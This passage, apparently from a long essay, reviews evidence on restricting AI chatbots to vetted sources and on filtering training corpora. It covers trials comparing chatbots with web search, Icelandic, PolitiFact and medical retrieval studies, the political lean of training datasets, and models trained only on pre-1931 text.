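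A government or company could also cite public protection to restrict sources on nearly everything, because almost any political opinion affects other people if enough voters hold it. Mill's defence of open discussion and the danger of political capture then count against a curated list as much as they would if its purpose were to protect readers from themselves.

Protecting a reputation is a more modest motive than protecting readers. A broadcaster that keeps an anonymous website out of its chatbot to avoid embarrassment makes no claim about what its audience can handle, so it avoids the charge of paternalism. But the same motive could lead a company to exclude accurate reporting that offends its customers or a regulator.

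Motives for withholding evidence are usually mixed. Jackson doubts that even judges are good examples of epistemic paternalism, since they care about the jury's beliefs mainly because they want to convict the guilty and free the innocent. An AI company may want accurate answers, fewer lawsuits and less controversy. Outsiders can't see which motive led to a particular exclusion, but they can more easily check what the list leaves out, whether users know about the omissions and whether users benefit from them.

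### A British test of chatbots and search

Evidence on whether readers need this protection comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the days after the July 2024 general election. When asked where they had got political information, 9% named AI chatbots. When asked what they used chatbots for, about 13% of all voters, or 32% of chatbot users, reported political use. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% considered them accurate, which shows trust but not that the answers were right.

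The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 UK residents. They assigned 584 to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 to an internet search engine. Each person researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Before and afterwards, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects. The two subjects they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

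Doing research made participants more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26. For comparison, participants agreed with true statements about one point more than with false ones on average, a gap of 0.67 on the same measure. The difference between chatbots and search was just 0.02, and chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner, in 18 minutes on average.

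The title's "as effectively" slightly overstates the result. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore found no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not rule out a modest one.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o its ordinary instructions, instructions to be persuasive, or instructions to support the user's existing beliefs. They again found no detectable difference in what people learned. In the main trial, researching a subject also moved people towards progressive opinions, by similar amounts whether they used chatbots or search. Some readers will attribute that shift to learning the facts, and others to a left-wing slant in the available sources.

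Participants who searched the open web for themselves learned something about politically charged subjects, which counts against the idea that ordinary adults come away worse informed unless someone removes the bad pages first. But the four subjects get a lot of reliable coverage, unlike the Michigan council race in which ChatGPT kept citing a site of unknown ownership. The participants had also agreed to spend time on research, which many people wouldn't do before voting, and the models are now well out of date.

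The trial had no group that used a vetted list, so it can't show whether one would have helped. Its averages also can't show how many people ended up believing more falsehoods than before. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument is about those people, and so is the burden-of-proof condition. To meet that condition, a list would have to help them without making the others worse informed.

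## Whether answers improve when search is limited to vetted material

Readers gain little from a vetted list, even one they have agreed to, unless it improves the answers they get. Researchers have tested whether vetted material improves AI answers about European politics, American political claims and medicine. It usually helped when it contained the answer. When the answer was missing, the model often declined to answer, and in one set of medical tests it did slightly worse than with no documents.

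### An archive and the open web in Iceland

The most direct comparison comes from the University of Iceland's service on European affairs, as it prepared for the referendum of August 2026. Einarsson and colleagues used an AI model to write 287 questions based on themes in the public debate. The questions covered policy arguments, the experience of countries such as Norway, and common misconceptions. Google's Gemini answered each question twice, once from the service's closed archive of expert-written articles and once by searching the open web.

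Five reviewers checked the answers against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether an answer addressed the question and whether it was accurate. The reviewers were social-science students with a background in European affairs, one of them an undergraduate, though the researchers call them domain experts. They produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

Web search answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations and the archive in 48.5%. Among the answers that did address the question, reviewers judged 85% of those from the web and 89% of those from the archive accurate. The researchers don't combine these figures, but multiplying them gives a rough picture of what 100 evaluations of each kind would contain:

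| Out of 100 evaluations | Open web search | Closed archive |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question accurately | 78 | 43 |
| Answered it inaccurately | 14 | 5 |
| Didn't answer it | 8 | 52 |

By this calculation, using the web instead of the archive added about four accurate answers for every inaccurate one. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the archive is the better choice only when one inaccurate answer does more harm than four accurate answers do good. A tax office might well think it does, since people can lose money by following wrong advice, but a service that explains a referendum might not. The ratio is approximate, because the difference between 85% and 89% could be due to chance, and because two reviewers checking the same answer disagreed about its accuracy roughly a quarter of the time.

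The coverage gap is much more certain. Reviewers checked both answers to 179 of the questions. Gemini answered 82 of these only when it searched the web and 8 only when it used the archive.

In 87% of the failures with the archive, the model told the user that the archive didn't contain enough information. Web search failed less often but in stranger ways. One answer consisted of the model's own search notes. Some questions rested on a false premise, such as that Iceland had adopted its 2011 draft constitution, and the model answered a slightly different question instead.

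The archive ends in 2013, which explains many of the gaps but probably not all of them. It failed in 59% of evaluations of questions about positions in the current debate, but also in 55% of those about historical context. A collection can also be too narrow, and updating it does not fix that.

When the archive covered a question, reviewers would have published 87% of its answers with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. However, the two figures cover different sets of questions, and the ones that experts had already written about may have been easier.

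### Sources that the reviewers rejected

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked (65 of 187) and in 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). These rates measure different things, because reviewers could flag a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and an archive article only as outdated. Reviewers also knew whether they were looking at a web page or at an article that the service's own editors had approved.

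The 35% figure is informative, but it can make the problem seem worse than it is. Web answers cited almost six sources on average, and reviewers flagged about 10% of all citations. Most flags also reflect one student's judgement, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

The weak sources were hard to detect from the answers alone. Einarsson and colleagues found that web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% and 93%). Slightly fewer were free of invented facts (84% and 92%), but that difference could be due to chance. Yet reviewers would have published only 47% of the answers with a flagged source, compared with 81% of the rest. An institution that checks its chatbot's answers only for fluency and relevance would therefore miss many bad citations.

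One reviewer flagged a source in one answer, where the model used it to support a fact, but accepted it in another, where the model used it to show what people were saying in the debate. An allowlist can't make this distinction because it admits or excludes a site for every purpose.

### A list that the model could ignore

The web search instructions included a long list of preferred sites, mostly those of governments, European institutions and statistical agencies. The researchers took the list from esbvaktin.is, an Icelandic project that checks claims about the referendum. When they reran the questions with and without the list, it raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. The experiment measured whether the model followed the list, not whether the sources were good, and many unlisted sites are respectable.

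One of those sites belongs to RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. The list left it out, although RÚV is the country's most widely used news source and the public rates it the most politically independent of the outlets surveyed. The model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. If software had enforced the list, it would have removed all 50 citations made with the list. The list's "reputable news outlets" also included the Irish branch of the European Movement, which campaigns for European integration. One of the student reviewers had rejected a page as not neutral because Iceland's European Movement had published it.

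Einarsson and colleagues also found that small technical changes can alter which sources a model cites. In the answers that the students reviewed, Gemini never cited RÚV and favoured outlets with right-leaning audiences. When the same model answered the same questions in the experiment with the list, it cited a politically neutral mix of outlets, with or without the list. The only differences the researchers could identify were that the runs took place a few days apart and that the model recorded its citations in a different format. An audit of a chatbot's sources may therefore not hold for another product that uses the same model.

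As a compromise, the researchers suggest letting web search use the service's own archive as well. Reviewers had noticed several web answers that didn't use a better article in the archive. Among the 179 questions for which reviewers assessed both answers, adding the archive would have supplied at most 8 answers that web search had missed. The benefit would therefore have to come mainly from better sources, and the team hasn't tested whether the model would select them.

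### Finding PolitiFact's rulings

A much larger experiment appears to favour vetted material overwhelmingly. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models had to predict which one it had given. The models first relied on their training, or on the open web if they could search it. The researchers then repeated the test, giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which software chose by their similarity to the claim.

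The researchers measured success by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 based on the model's precision and recall for each rating. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a rating that agreed with PolitiFact. Recall is the share of claims with that PolitiFact rating that the model rated the same way. The F1 score for each rating is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

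For example, when GPT-4o had both web search and the summaries, practically all of its "Pants on Fire" ratings matched PolitiFact's, so its precision was 1.00. But it identified only 64% of the claims PolitiFact rated that way, so its F1 for the rating was 0.78. Macro F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for all six ratings, so a model can't do well by getting only the common ratings right.

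The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. These are some of the scores behind that average:

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| o1, a reasoning model without web search | 0.38 | 0.91 |
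| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model without web search | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Most of the models in the average had no web access, so the 233% gain mainly reflects the difference between having vetted documents and having no documents. GPT-4o allows a fairer comparison. It scored 0.76 with open search alone and 0.90 with the summaries alone. Adding the summaries to open search improved its score by 21%, a useful gain but much smaller than 233%.

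The larger problem is that each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included summaries for the claims in the test. For about 98% of claims, the right summary was among the six that the model received. A model could therefore score well by finding and copying the verdict. If PolitiFact had got a claim wrong, a model that repeated the mistake would have been marked correct.

DeVerna and colleagues showed that most models can find and repeat a ruling, but did not show that they can judge an open dispute. GPT-4o often did much the same with open search, since 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article. Finding a ruling is still useful, because politicians and social media users often repeat claims that fact-checkers have already dealt with. It doesn't help answer how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, because no database holds an agreed verdict.

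The experiment provides only weak evidence about how the models would handle a database with large gaps, because the right summary was missing for only about 3% of claims. The researchers told the models to choose "Not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant, but the models often gave a rating anyway. Gemini in Iceland, by contrast, usually responded that the archive had too little information.

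An allowlist would also have made little difference to the sources the GPT models found by searching. According to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of those sources had a "generally credible" score from NewsGuard. They leaned left overall, and a list based on NewsGuard's scores would barely have changed that. The models' remaining errors must have come mostly from failing to find the right page or misjudging what it meant.

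The newest of the 15 models date from early 2025, and current chatbots are much better at searching. In NPR and NewsGuard's test, they usually debunked the foreign propaganda using the open web. That task was easier than choosing among six ratings, so the results aren't directly comparable, but repeating the PolitiFact experiment today would probably show a smaller gap between open search and the curated summaries.

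### Medical assistants with vetted literature

Newer models have been tested in medicine, where a vetted collection should do well because the professional literature covers most of what doctors ask. The best-known specialised assistant is OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors. According to a profile titled *OpenEvidence*, the company says it trained its model on peer-reviewed medical science. It began with free material from American government agencies and later licensed journals such as the New England Journal of Medicine. The chatbot does not answer requests outside medicine.

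*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in June 2026 in which 149 American doctors compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of three models that could search the web, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The doctors saw two answers at a time to a question in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them. The 620 main questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence in their work.

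The researchers scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Ties were common. OpenEvidence clearly led Claude, for example, though doctors preferred its accuracy in only 38.1% of comparisons between the two.

OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources. The doctors in this main comparison saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged the sources from how the answers described the evidence. Among a separate group of doctors who did see the citations, the lead was 59.3 points, though the citations may also have helped some of them guess which system wrote which answer.

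OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 149 completed the survey. Doctors with an OpenEvidence account favoured it by 33.8 points on accuracy, and those without one favoured it by 22.6. On questions from HealthBench, a test developed by OpenAI, its lead shrank to 14.1 points.

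Another study published that month reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another specialised assistant. The general models did better on both 500 benchmark questions and 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. A panel of three AI models judged the benchmark answers. For the doctors' queries, three doctors from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source.

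OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It argued that the general models had trained on the benchmark questions, a problem peer reviewers had also raised. It also said the authors had once asked for access to its system to build a competing product and hadn't disclosed this. Eric Oermann, who led the research, stands by the study and its disclosures. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, thought the doctors' ratings were among the most convincing parts of the study, but suggested that general models' greater fluency helps them in such ratings.

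The studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different sources. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from an institution's ChatGPT system. In each study, then, the kind of assistant that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may bring different problems to each kind. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion.

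*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm medical advice from AI systems could do, and four specialised clinical tools that retrieve medical documents had the lowest error rates. The test used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variations on them. Specialists rated how much good or harm 4,249 possible actions would do. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

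More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or treatment the patient needed. Keeping unreliable pages out of a search doesn't prevent these errors unless the approved pages supply what is missing. When the researchers prompted the systems to give more complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools still performed better as a group.

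Smaller comparisons point in different directions:

- In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for a heart valve. The margin of error was wide, from barely any advantage to about six times.
- For *Battle of the Bots*, researchers put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 tools. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot came top, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
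- In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, a test of writing about eye medicine, OpenEvidence was the only tool whose citations were all accurate and complete.

None of these comparisons can show that vetting the sources caused the difference, because OpenEvidence also has its own training, instructions and layout, all designed for doctors. Feng and colleagues attribute its success to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, which involves much more than choosing sources.

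### When good documents make an answer worse

Testing the same model with and without the documents makes their effect easier to isolate. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, did this with GPT-4o and a small Llama model. The collection was mostly medical papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks, but also included Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts assessed the answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of an American medical licensing exam.

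The documents made the answers slightly worse. With them, the share of answers free of factual errors fell by 6 points from 68% for GPT-4o and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. The experts found that only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant to the question. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant.

Vetting a source for reliability doesn't ensure that it is relevant to the question. A reliable textbook may contain nothing that applies to a particular patient. Llama and GPT-4o also had trouble filtering out irrelevant passages, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. The drop was smaller for GPT-4o, from 97.1% to 95.2%.

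Irrelevant documents can also lead a model to leave out facts it would have included without them. The experts had a list of facts that a good answer needed to include. Llama included facts missing from the retrieved passages 51.3% of the time when it worked from its training alone, but only 44.8% of the time when it had the passages.

Kim and colleagues then improved the search. One program removed irrelevant passages, and another used the model's first attempt at an answer to search again. On the hardest of five multiple-choice tests, together they raised Llama's score by 8.2 points and GPT-4o's by 6.6, compared with using no documents. GPT-4o didn't improve on the three tests where it had already scored above 86%. Both models are old, and current ones routinely rewrite their own searches, so the original loss may now be smaller or absent. But the same collection made answers worse with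 one search method and better with another, so a good system needs effective search as well as good sources.

### Enforced lists, balance and readers

None of these experiments tested the policy a company is most likely to consider, which is to let a current model search the live web but have software block every site that isn't on an up-to-date allowlist. The Icelandic archive was closed and thirteen years old, and the list of preferred sites was only a suggestion. Enforcing that list would have removed about four in five citations, but it might have removed a smaller share of answers, because the model could have searched the permitted sites more thoroughly. A fair test would give the same model the same questions with and without an enforced list, and hide from reviewers which answers were produced with it.

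Reviewers would also need to judge whether an answer was balanced. The Icelandic criteria didn't include this, and Einarsson and colleagues recommend adding it. Neither PolitiFact's ratings nor doctors' preferences can measure balance. On a question such as the minimum wage, reviewers from opposing camps would each have to agree that an answer stated their position fairly. An allowlist could make answers more accurate but less balanced, and these experiments would not have detected the loss of balance.

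The effect on readers is also unknown. DeVerna and colleagues didn't measure what people came to believe after reading the models' ratings. Similarly, Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these medical assistants improves patients' health.

The Icelandic team also didn't study what people do after a refusal, since it tested the service before the public could use it. Someone who learns that the archive has no answer might look for a good newspaper, ask an unrestricted chatbot or give up. If most people turn to an unrestricted chatbot, the refusal will only delay their seeing the pages that the archive was meant to exclude. If most give up, voters would have been no better informed after asking about half of the questions in the Icelandic test.

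## What filtering the training corpus does to a model

An allowlist leaves the model unchanged. To change what the model learns, its developer has to filter the training text, which is already routine. Most developers start from Common Crawl, an enormous public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that one well-known training set keeps only about 1%. Developers usually filter to remove spam, gibberish and abuse. Filtering out unreliable or one-sided views would use the same tools but be much harder.

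### Keywords, classifiers and thresholds

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to decide which ones to remove. The method that takes the least computation is a keyword list, which flags every document containing certain words. It is fast because it ignores what the words mean, but this also leads to mistakes. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of Polish texts printed between 1800 and 1918 and needed keywords to identify later texts. "Stalin" was unreliable because it also appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. Dates were unreliable too, because scanning software had misread an encyclopedia's "1289" as "1989", and a genuine text from 1908 mentioned a loan that would run until 1968.

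A classifier is slower but takes context into account. Developers train a small language model on documents labelled by people or other models. The trained model then scores each new document, for example by the probability that it concerns an unwanted subject, and the software removes every document that scores above a threshold the developers choose.

Even an accurate classifier can remove many documents by mistake when its targets are rare. Suppose 20,000 documents in a million are targets, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It will remove 18,000 documents correctly and 19,600 by mistake. A higher threshold would reduce the mistaken removals but miss more targets.

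### Whose text gets removed

These mistakes affect some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four published filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two were keyword lists, one of slurs and one of sexual words, and two were classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The paper also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use.

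The audit compared groups using only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The sexual-word list caught 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. It also caught 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. It caught 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while the two classifiers caught 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. The list ignores context, and earlier research cited in the audit found that such lists also remove pages by sex educators. The slur list caught a slightly smaller share of mentions of transgender people than of people who aren't transgender, because it doesn't include slurs aimed at transgender people.

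Classifiers also make odd mistakes. One flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, but a reviewer wanted to keep the sentence for people who have warts.

That reviewer was one of two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure how often filters are wrong in general. The students also disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

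Some of the flagged sentences were political, including an accusation that the Democrats were using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrail models classified it as unsafe. One student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. A developer who used a guardrail model to clean a training corpus could therefore remove political opinions without intending to. Stranisci and colleagues didn't train any models, so how much such losses change a model's answers is unknown.

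### Removing a subject

The best evidence that a filter can remove a body of knowledge comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to build models that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, even if users could download and retrain them. They used an AI model to extract keywords from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. Any training document with two or more of those keywords could go to a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

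The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). One model got unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers used only the keyword list to filter the main phase of training, which removed 8.42% of documents. In the final phase they tried two methods. The keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had caught.

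Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of risky biology, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of that kind of text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

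A filtered model can still use material removed from its training data if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions with Claude's help, each based on a biology paper's abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could therefore restore much of what the filter removed, and a company that wanted to keep a view away from its users would have to restrict retrieval as well.

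O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous biology out of training and let its chatbot retrieve it only for trusted users. A similar design might suit contested questions. The model would learn little about a dispute in training and receive vetted documents from each side when someone asks about it. The biology test doesn't show that this would work, because its questions were easy for anyone with the abstract in front of them. Weighing two economists' arguments about the minimum wage takes background knowledge, some of which a filter might have removed.

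### Removing one side of a dispute

Risky biology has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents. People who disagree about the minimum wage use the same words, so a keyword list would catch both sides or neither. To separate the two sides, a filter would need a classifier that identifies each document's position.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used an AI model as a classifier of this kind for eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. On 200 documents that two people had labelled by hand, its average precision was 77% and its average recall 88%. With those rates, almost one in four of the documents a filter removed would be removed by mistake, and it would miss about one in eight of the documents it was meant to remove. It would probably do worse on a whole corpus, where political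 documents are much rarer than in the test. The two people also disagreed on some labels, especially about public finances.

Even if a filter removed every text arguing for one side, some of that side's arguments would remain in its opponents' rebuttals. The model would then learn those arguments mainly as opponents describe them, which Mill thought was a poor way for people to learn an argument.

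O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters work on precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not on attitudes, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Their examples of attitudes are toxicity and loyalty to a particular set of principles. Some research on toxic text supports them. Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that training on toxic text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later (summarised by Mohri and colleagues). According to O'Brien and colleagues, Li's team and another group both found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand a behaviour to avoid it.

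Taking a side in politics seems more like having an attitude than knowing a fact about viruses. If the comparison holds, a model that had never read one side's case wouldn't necessarily be neutral or safe from that side's propaganda, and it might be worse at recognising that propaganda in search results. But the evidence concerns insults and dangerous requests, and may not apply to politics.

### Low-quality text and very large models

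Large models also seem to benefit from text that quality filters throw away. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared it with what was left after each of five filters:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
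| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these tests and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that aren't duplicates and that a classifier rates highly | 2.1% |

Researchers trained models of several sizes on unfiltered text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating each version many times. They measured prediction loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token in other texts. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better with most of the filters. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. One reason may be that the filters left so little text. DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1% of the original, about 14 million tokens.

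The researchers also mixed in extra web pages with the words in random order, and a large enough model eventually did better with these pages than without them. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

Larger samples, of up to 10 billion tokens, gave similar results with models of up to 7 billion weights, though Mohri and colleagues compared these samples only with RefinedWeb. As the amount of text grew, the unfiltered version needed more training to outperform the filtered one. Extending this trend to a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl, they estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times one forecast for 2030. This is a bold extrapolation, since the copy is 24,000 times the size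 of their largest sample. They still expect filtering to help developers who have too little computing power to reach 10³⁰ operations.

Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, whether or not it's true, and this is the more important limit for contested questions. A model's score can improve because it has become better at predicting a conspiracy theorist's next sentence. The experiments don't show which claims the models' output would support, and the researchers didn't fine-tune the models to answer questions.

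They do expect systematically false text to do harm. A model trained often enough on the statement that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn that it is. But they argue that such text is rare. To check this, they had GPT-5 mini compare web pages with textbook questions. For each astronomy question, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. However, few people have a motive to publish false answers to astronomy questions. The ratio could easily be reversed for a claim that a propaganda network has invented and copied across hundreds of sites.

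Scattered errors may matter less than consistent ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach filtered models false biology, not just leave them ignorant, by training them on AI-written versions of the biology documents with the facts changed. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on real biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents didn't form a coherent set of beliefs because the AI had rewritten them one at a time. Propaganda campaigns and partisan literatures repeat the same story, so models may learn it more readily.

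### The politics of ordinary training text

Most training sets contain little politics, and what they do contain leans left. Ceron and colleagues sampled six datasets used to train three families of open models, and had two AI models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral:

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
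|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later general training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Main training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Main training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | First fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Second fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

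The true imbalance may be greater, because in tests the sorting missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. One statement was that childcare should be free at least three days a week. They varied the wording of the statements and instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single wording. Across the eight policy issues, the average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training text was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Pythia it was only 0.66, which could be due to chance.

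This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation rests on eight points. The main training sets are so alike (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that changing the text would change the model.

The datasets' makers collected and filtered them in different ways, yet the datasets lean in the same direction on all eight issues and differ mainly in how strongly. Ordinary quality filters therefore don't seem to change a corpus's politics much, and a company that wanted a balanced corpus would have to select documents by viewpoint. It would also have to watch its fine-tuning examples, which were the most lopsided in the study. But OLMo 3 leaned the same way before fine-tuning, so those examples can't fully explain its lean.

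Ceron and colleagues want developers to publish what is in their training text, so that outsiders can trace a model's opinions to it. They prefer this to using equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents, and they point out that giving every opinion the same space could mean including defences of Nazism.

### Models that have read only old texts

A cut-off date is a simple way to leave one side out of a dispute, because it removes everything argued since. Several teams have trained models this way, mainly to study history or to test whether a model can predict later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

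Talkie's answers are predictably out of date. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that they treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Levine and colleagues warn that the answers also reflect the culture and values of the model's training texts and can offend users.

Kocur trained three small models on the Polish corpus and warns that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, give a similar warning about TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-weight model with a 1913 cut-off, but they didn't measure its opinions. About 98% of its corpus is books from Harvard's library collections, so it reflects what reached an American university's shelves rather than what most people thought in 1913.

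People can nevertheless take such a model as a guide to its period. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk with either Talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and guess its moral judgements. The questions were adapted from old opinion surveys, and one was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Before and afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. Since GPT-5.5 is also a far more capable model, the age of the training text may not explain the whole difference. The participants also knew what kind of text their model had learned from, which users of an ordinary chatbot with a filtered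 corpus usually wouldn't know.

Keeping later knowledge out was difficult, even though a date is a much clearer test than a viewpoint. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a classifier meant to catch such text. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to library records that date every volume of a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes through. They add that modern values may also have leaked in and are harder to detect than facts.

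Fine-tuning can also introduce influences that filtering the corpus was meant to exclude. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate Talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and concede that this inevitably made Talkie's behaviour more modern.

They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using Talkie's design and the same amount of computing, which makes it a better comparison than GPT-5.5. They compared the two models' abilities but not their opinions. The modern twin did better on average, and leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead in knowledge. The twins differ in more than the period of their training text, because scanning errors make old text much harder to learn from. In one test, models trained on machine-scanned pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Some automatic cleaning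 raised that to about 70%.

### The missing comparison

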